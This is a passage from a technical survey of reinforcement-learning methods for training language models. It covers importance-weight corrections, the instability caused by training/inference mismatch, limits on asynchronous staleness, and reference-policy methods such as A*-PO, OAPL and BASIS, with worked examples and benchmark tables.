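Suppose a response begins with X or Y, each with probability 0.5, and gets a reward of 1 after X and 0 after Y. After X, the policy also chooses between A and B, with the same probabilities, weights and cap as above. This choice doesn't affect the reward, so its true gradient is zero. But the weighted score averages −0.04 after X, where the reward is always high, and the leave-one-out estimate averages 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.04) = −0.01. Training therefore slowly makes A rarer, even though A and B earn the same reward.

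*Score centring* solves this problem by subtracting the average weighted score at each position from each token's weighted score there. Han and Hu analyse the method and credit it to Marek and Ryabinin (2026). The average at each position is a sum over the vocabulary, so it is tractable to compute exactly, unlike the average over whole responses. The method needs both policies' full next-token distributions, which take a lot of memory. Han and Hu recommend score centring whenever a method limits token weights, and the group-mean baseline alone for whole-response weights.

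### Collapse from rounding differences

The zero-mismatch study built a generation program, VeXact, whose probabilities match those of the training software exactly. It then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics with REINFORCE, using each batch for a single update. The comparison run differed only in using vLLM, a standard generation program:

| | Training reward | Score on the 2024 AIME |
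|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts also became unstable with vLLM. The responses were otherwise fresh, so this is strong evidence that numerical mismatch alone can ruin a run.

The study then used GRPO with four updates per batch. The ratio in PPO's clipping rule needs the probability of each token under the policy that generated it, and many programs recompute that probability with the training software. The ratio is then exactly 1 before the first update, which hides the mismatch. With VeXact, the training reward of the 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to almost zero. Runs with other random seeds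 led to the same conclusion.

Using the generation software's probabilities avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. Correct weights make the gradient unbiased for the policy as the training software computes it, but the model then runs in the generation software. In a short test on school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when the training and generation software matched.

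Combining truncated token weights with the rejection of responses that had a large accumulated mismatch gave results close to VeXact's. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* cautions that developers have little basis for choosing the thresholds without a reference run.

Zheng and colleagues created an even harder case by generating text with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit ones. They trained another 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics. With fresh responses, REINFORCE with token weights was the most stable method they tried, and removing the weights made training collapse quickly. When they reused batches, stable training also required clipping and *routing replay*, which makes the training software use the experts chosen earlier for the same text.

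Routing replay reduces the mismatch but changes the policy being trained, because the current model might have chosen other experts. It brought no benefit with fresh responses. Replaying the experts that the training software had chosen for the older policy worked best with two updates per batch, but replaying the generation software's choices was better with four or eight. DeepSeek also splits its batches across several updates, and found that keeping the generation software's routing was crucial for stability.

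### Asynchronous training in practice

Asynchronous training can work with a learned reward. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot about 40% faster than a synchronous run, with the same final performance. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model trained about 70% faster and reached the same accuracy. Of the RLHF algorithms they tested, online DPO was most robust to older responses, and larger policies were more robust than small ones. Further attempts to save compute reduced performance.

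Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with responses up to 10 updates old, using whole-response weights truncated at 8. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the divergence between sampler and policy jumped and accuracy fell sharply. They saw the same sequence on other tasks, so the effective sample size is a useful warning sign.

Their remedy, VCPO, multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size relative to its value in a fresh batch. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of normal, the step is half as large. VCPO also replaces the group mean with a baseline that gives more weight to responses with large importance weights and large scores. The results were:

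| Task | Lag limit | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzles | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The claimed 2.5-fold speedup comes from the last row, but the asynchronous run made 220 updates and the synchronous run made 300, so the speedup per update is about 1.8-fold.

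VCPO's updates are biased because it takes its smallest steps on batches that contain rare responses with huge weights, and those responses balance the many with small weights. The effect resembles that of gradient clipping, which can be worth using despite its bias if training would otherwise collapse.

### How much staleness is tolerable?

Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, control the effective sample size in another way. They raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, choosing the largest power that keeps the effective sample size above a target. A power of 1 leaves the weights as they are, and 0 makes them equal. Yang and colleagues instead narrow PPO's clipping range for the tokens with the largest mismatch. FlashREINFORCE updates once per batch and drops whole responses whose tokens have, on average, changed too much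 in probability. With mathematics or related tool-use tasks, these studies found:

| Study and method | Model size | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, before their change | 30 billion | 8 | Score peaked near 0.34, then fell to 0.14 |
| Yang and colleagues, narrower clipping and routing replay | 30 billion | 8 | Best AIME 2024 score 34.8%, against 35.8% at lag 1 |
| Hu and colleagues, FlashREINFORCE with routing replay | 30 billion | 8 | Stable for 1,450 updates |
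| Huang and colleagues, truncated weights | 7 billion | 10 | Collapsed |
| Huang and colleagues, VCPO | 7 billion | 128 | Matched synchronous training |
| Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, GRPO | 1.7 billion | 32 | 34.2% average accuracy |
| Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, TETPO | 1.7 billion | 32 | 44.4% average accuracy |

A lag of 8 therefore ruined one run but was harmless in others with models of the same size. No single limit works for every run, partly because lag counts updates, not how far each one moves the policy. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) used GRPO without extra corrections and varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between copies of the weights. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that number. Lowering the rate sometimes only delayed the collapse.

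This relation also limits the benefit of asynchronous training. If asynchrony doubles the number of updates per hour but requires a quarter of the learning rate, training may become slower overall. Asynchrony helps if the original learning rate was well below the limit, or if a correction such as VCPO raises that limit. Huang and colleagues found no further speedup beyond a lag of 10, so their result at a lag of 128 is a stress test, not a recommended setting.

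Short runs can also make a method look safer than it is. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with FlashREINFORCE at a lag of about 4 improved from 21.7% to 33.7% accuracy on two AIME competitions over 6,000 updates. Without the rule for dropping responses, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. Masking individual tokens instead of dropping responses led to a collapse near update 1,200. Huang and colleagues' main comparisons ended within 400 updates, too early to show either problem.

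The studies also disagree about the best correction. Zheng and colleagues consider whole-response weights too noisy and use token weights with clipping instead. Huang and colleagues found that truncated whole-response weights delayed collapse longer than any other clipping or masking method they tried. FlashREINFORCE uses token weights without PPO's clipping. These results come from different models, response lengths and amounts of reuse, all of which affect how noisy the weights are and how much the token approximation leaves out.

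Training on older responses doesn't necessarily lower a model's peak performance. Once Zheng and colleagues stabilised training, runs with fresh and reused responses reached similar peak scores. Shah and colleagues' earlier KL experiments stayed stable at asynchrony levels of up to 20 with a suitable penalty. But there is little evidence on large lags for RLHF with a learned reward, so an average lag of one to four updates, as in Dong and colleagues' runs, is a more cautious choice than the extremes in the table.

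## When are responses drawn from the reference policy, and what does that save?

The reference policy never changes, so a program can generate all of its responses before training starts and reuse them in any later run with the same reference policy and prompts. Generation doesn't have to wait for policy updates, so a few slow responses delay the job once instead of at every training step.

Estimating the objective J requires the reference policy's probabilities but no samples from it. Developers sample from the reference policy to compare its responses with the current policy's, to form training pairs for losses such as DPO, to compute baselines, and to estimate how high J could go.

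### Win rates need both kinds of sample

A policy's win rate is the probability that a judge prefers its response to the reference's response to the same prompt:

W(θ) = E_{x∼D, y∼π_θ(·|x), z∼π_ref(·|x)} [ P(y beats z | x) ].

In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), Zhang and Ranganath argue that some form of win rate is the only sensible way to evaluate a model from preference data alone. They prove that no other measure is consistent with both which responses people prefer and how often the model gives them.

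To estimate W, a program draws a prompt x, one response y from the current policy and one response z from the reference, and records 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. Averaging over the judge's verdict, then the two responses, then the prompt gives W(θ), so the batch average is unbiased for the same reasons as Ĵ. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same one-against-one estimate. The program must sample from both policies because two responses from the same policy would give a win rate of one half whatever θ is.

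Only the current policy's response contributes a score to the gradient. The probability of drawing x, y and z is D(x) × π_θ(y|x) × π_ref(z|x), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the middle term depends on θ. Therefore

∇W(θ) = E[ (1 if y wins, otherwise 0) × ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

In the two-response example, suppose the judge always prefers A to B and picks at random between identical responses. The reference gives each response half the time, so A wins 75% of its comparisons and B wins 25%. At p = 0.2 the win rate is 0.35, and the gradient estimate averages 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.08. This matches the derivative of W = 0.25 + 0.5p with respect to the logit of p, which is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8. A program that also added the policy's score for the reference response z would average 0.06.

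Ordinary RLHF avoids the second sample by averaging the log-odds of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats z are r(y) − r(z). The average of r(z) over the reference's responses doesn't depend on θ, so it can be dropped, leaving the average of r(y). Zhang and Ranganath also show that DPO lacks this link to win rate, since a lower DPO loss can come with a lower win rate. In their experiments, though, methods that optimise win rate directly did worse than the theory would suggest, and how well the optimisation went mattered more than the choice of win-rate objective.

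*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) still trains a policy against an opponent, usually the reference policy. It first trains a model that scores one response against another, then uses that model to train the policy.

### Storing a bank of reference responses

A program can store M reference responses per prompt with their rewards and count how many of them a new response beats, instead of drawing a new z for every y. If the judge is a reward model, the comparisons take almost no compute.

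The bank of stored responses does not change during training, so errors from an unlucky draw don't average out over many steps. Given a fixed bank, the estimate is unbiased for the win rate against that bank. If the bank holds only one response per prompt, every response that beats it gets the same reward of 1, so improving further does not raise the reward.

DPO can also train on pairs from the bank, as it can on any fixed dataset, but those pairs don't include the new mistakes the policy starts making during training.

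Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use a bank to optimise best-of-k without generating groups of responses during training. For rewards of 1 and 0, they prove that best-of-k with a KL penalty has the same best policy as J with the reward for a correct response multiplied by k(1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹. Here p\* is the best policy's success rate on the prompt. It follows from the reference's success rate q by solving

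k(1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹ = β log[ p\*(1 − q) / (q(1 − p\*)) ].

With k = 4 and β = 0.5, a correct response gets 0.62 on a prompt that the reference policy solves 20% of the time, and 0.03 on one that it solves 80% of the time. One fresh response per prompt is then enough, and Matrenok and colleagues report matching a method that needs several while using a fraction of the responses. We still have to estimate q from the bank. If the bank holds no correct response to a prompt, the estimate is 0 and the equation has no solution.

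### The best achievable value

Reference samples can also show how high J could go on a prompt if the policy could be any distribution at all. Call this value V\*(x). To find it, take the best policy from the derivation of DPO,

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective for any policy π, the terms in π_ref cancel:

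E_π[ r − β log(π/π_ref) ] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π\*, so the best value is

V\*(x) = β log E_{y∼π_ref(·|x)} [ exp(r(x, y)/β) ].

V\* can be estimated using only samples from the reference policy, even though it describes a policy that nobody has trained yet. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, V\* is 0.1 × log(0.5 + 0.5e¹⁰) ≈ 0.93.

### A\*-PO

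Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, turned this into a training method called A\*-PO. Before training, it draws N reference responses to each prompt and computes V̂, which is the formula for V\* with the sample average in place of the expectation. During training, it draws one response per prompt from the current policy and lowers the squared error

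( β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x, y) − V̂(x)) )².

If V̂ = V\*, the best policy makes this error zero for every response. For a fresh response, the gradient of the squared error is

2β × ( β log(π_θ/π_ref) − r + V̂ ) × score.

Because V̂ is fixed for each prompt and the scores average to zero, the expected gradient is −2β∇J. A\*-PO on fresh responses is therefore REINFORCE on the penalised reward with V̂ as the baseline, so an error in V̂ adds noise but no bias. Brantley and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of policies, but the argument works for any policy.

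They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset with N = 8. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 5,000 problems with a context of 16,384 tokens. The times for the MATH runs include the sampling before training. Accuracy is measured on MATH-500 in the first three rows and averaged over four competitions in the last.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | A\*-PO |
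|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.8 hours, 57.0% | 15.0 hours, 58.0% | 6.9 hours, 57.8% |
| 3 billion | 13.6 hours, 65.8% | 18.3 hours, 66.0% | 8.8 hours, 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 20.5 hours, 74.4% | 20.2 hours, 73.2% | 11.0 hours, 76.2% |
| 1.5 billion, long responses | 88 hours, 21.5% | 90 hours, 21.0% | 49 hours, 21.6% |

A\*-PO, GRPO and PPO reached about the same accuracy, but A\*-PO took half to two thirds as long as the other two. In 25 passes through the MATH problems, GRPO generated 375,000 responses, two per prompt in each pass, while A\*-PO generated 187,500 plus 60,000 from the reference policy. So most of the time saved over GRPO comes from generating one response per prompt instead of two. PPO also generated one, but had to train a critic as large as the policy.

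### What eight samples can miss

V̂ takes the logarithm of a sample average, so it is too low on average, and the bias can be huge if the reference rarely succeeds. For rewards of 1 and 0 and a reference success rate of q,

V\* = β log(1 − q + q e^(1/β)).

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, V\* is about 0.54. Eight reference samples contain no success 92% of the time, and V̂ is then 0. With one success among the eight, V̂ is 0.79. The estimate is never close to V\*, and it averages only 0.06.

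This error does little harm when training uses fresh responses, because it then affects only the baseline. It would matter a great deal with stored responses. If a program kept V̂ = 0 and minimised the squared error over a large set of reference responses to the same prompt, training would converge to a policy that succeeds about 22% of the time, whereas the best policy succeeds 99.6% of the time.

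Brantley and colleagues used β = 1/2 to compute V̂ and β = 0.001 in the training loss. With β = 1/2, V\* for this prompt is only 0.03, so missing the rare success changes V̂ little. V̂ then no longer estimates the best value for the objective they trained on, but it can still serve as a baseline. Their accuracy stopped improving at about N = 8.

They also tried dropping every prompt that the reference failed in all eight attempts. This cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy on MATH-500. But this filter would discard 92% of the prompts that the reference solves once in a hundred attempts, which are among those where training has the most to gain.

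*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids estimating the logarithm for a learned reward by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of exp(quantile/β) is then exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1), so for β = 0.1, V\* is 0.77 on every prompt. The quantiles still have to be estimated from samples. With eight stored responses, a response that scores higher than all eight gets a quantile of 1, whether it is in the reference's top 10% or its top 0.1%.

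### Coverage by the reference

These failures have a common cause, which is that reference samples say little about responses the reference rarely gives. In their theory of post-training, Huang and colleagues measure *coverage* as the average over prompts of

1 / (the probability that the model gives a best response).

This is the expected number of draws needed to get a best response, so lower is better. The hardest prompts dominate the average. If the reference policy produces a best response with probability 1/2 on half the prompts and 1/1000 on the others, the average is 501.

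How much coverage matters depends on how far the policy is meant to move. For the prompt with q = 0.01, the table shows, at several values of β, the best policy, the importance weight that a correct reference response would need to represent that policy, and the effective sample size as a share of the reference responses.

| β | Best policy's success rate | Weight of a correct response | Effective share of the sample |
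|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 6.9 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 60 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 99.6 | 1% |

Reference samples are nearly as good as fresh ones when the penalty is so strong that the policy barely improves, but at β = 0.1, a thousand of them are only about as useful as ten fresh ones. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves a related result for tasks with several steps. Reference data cover the best policy up to a power law, whose exponent grows with the number of steps divided by β. The paper also shows that when β is small and many actions are rare, the obvious estimator, which uses the observed averages without adjustment, can fail, while a more pessimistic estimator that penalises uncertainty does not.

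In an early method, *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained on existing texts, treating them as samples from the reference and multiplying each by its importance weight. The weights made the loss fluctuate so much that training was unstable, so the researchers clipped the weights. They also dropped every text that scored below the reference's expected reward. On a standard RLHF dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the resulting 7-billion-parameter models earned about the same average reward as DPO, and human judges rated them the most helpful and safe. Stored text can therefore be enough for a moderate improvement, though clipping is meant to discourage large moves away from the reference.

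### Letting the reference move

Huang and colleagues propose one way to remedy poor coverage, which is to replace the reference as the policy improves. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, with a method called OAPL. A lagged copy of the policy generates the responses and serves as the reference in the KL penalty. OAPL computes V̂ from each group of these responses and minimises the same squared error as A\*-PO. Every L updates, it replaces the copy with the current policy and discards the old responses.

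OAPL needs no importance weights, because if V̂ = V\*, the best policy makes the squared error zero on responses from any sampler. With a finite group, V̂ has errors, and because the responses are no longer fresh, those errors can change which policy training reaches. Ritter and colleagues call the method unbiased, but this is true only in the limit of large groups. In their mathematics experiments, they tried β = 1 and β = 5 in V̂, which are large enough to keep V̂ close to the group's average reward and make its bias small.

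When the reference moves, nothing keeps the final policy close to the original model. This suited the automatically checked tasks that Ritter and colleagues used, but it would be riskier with a learned reward.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics using OAPL with L = 50 scored higher on three sets of competition problems than one trained using GRPO with importance weights, even though GRPO used responses that were at most one update old. OAPL also remained stable with L = 100.

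The test of OAPL on code came close to sampling from the reference policy alone. Starting from a 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers generated eight responses to each training prompt, dropped the prompts with no correct response, and trained for about 400 updates without generating new responses. They then generated responses to 4,000 prompts with the improved model and made four training passes over them. On 279 programming problems, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting model with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early responses count as half.

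This is good evidence that two large rounds of sampling can replace hundreds of small ones when the starting model already solves many of the problems. The comparison slightly favours OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints, and DeepCoder scored lower in their tests than its developers had reported.

### A baseline from a large cache

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use reference samples only for the baseline, where an error adds noise but not bias. The reference's own success rate q becomes a poor baseline as the policy improves. BASIS therefore uses the success rate of the best policy for some β,

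q e^(1/β) / (1 − q + q e^(1/β)),

and chooses β at each step to fit the rewards in the current batch. Early in training the chosen β is large and the formula gives roughly q. By about step 80, β had settled near 0.4, which turns a reference success rate of 25% into a prediction of 80%.

BASIS then compares the predictions with the rewards for the other prompts in the batch. If those rewards are higher than predicted, it scales the prediction up by a common factor. This step doesn't use a response's own reward, but that reward slightly influences the choice of β, so the baseline isn't quite independent of it. Choosing β from the previous batch would fix this.

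With one response per prompt, BASIS estimated success rates more accurately than the average of eight fresh responses did. Gong, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 17,398 mathematics problems, with 512 responses per step. They combined BASIS with GRPO and two of its variants, and report average accuracy over seven tests:

| Algorithm | Eight responses per prompt, 300 steps | BASIS, 150 steps |
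|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.5 hours, 47.1% | 8.3 hours, 47.3% |
| GPG | 14.0 hours, 49.2% | 6.4 hours, 48.3% |
| GSPO | 14.4 hours, 50.2% | 7.2 hours, 48.1% |

BASIS was faster because it stopped after half as many steps. When run for 300 steps, it took 16.6, 12.7 and 14.3 hours, about as long as the others. A fair test of the time saved would also need the accuracy of the eight-response runs at step 150.

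The hours in the table also exclude the time spent drawing reference samples. BASIS drew 64 responses to every prompt in advance, or 1.1 million, compared with 76,800 during training. Gong, Xu and colleagues say this took "a few hours" on the same four GPUs. That is fast for 14 times as many responses, and is possible because generation ran as one uninterrupted job. But a few hours is a large part of the roughly seven hours that the table shows as saved, so a single run saves much less. The researchers put the sampling time at well below 5% of training time by sharing the samples across many experiments. A smaller cache would take less time to generate but would make the estimates less accurate. Going from 8 to 64 reference responses per prompt cut their squared error by more than half.

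BASIS was also tested with a learned reward, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on prompts from the dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Late in training, BASIS reached a higher learned reward than two other methods that use one response per prompt, plain REINFORCE and REINFORCE with the batch's average reward as the baseline.
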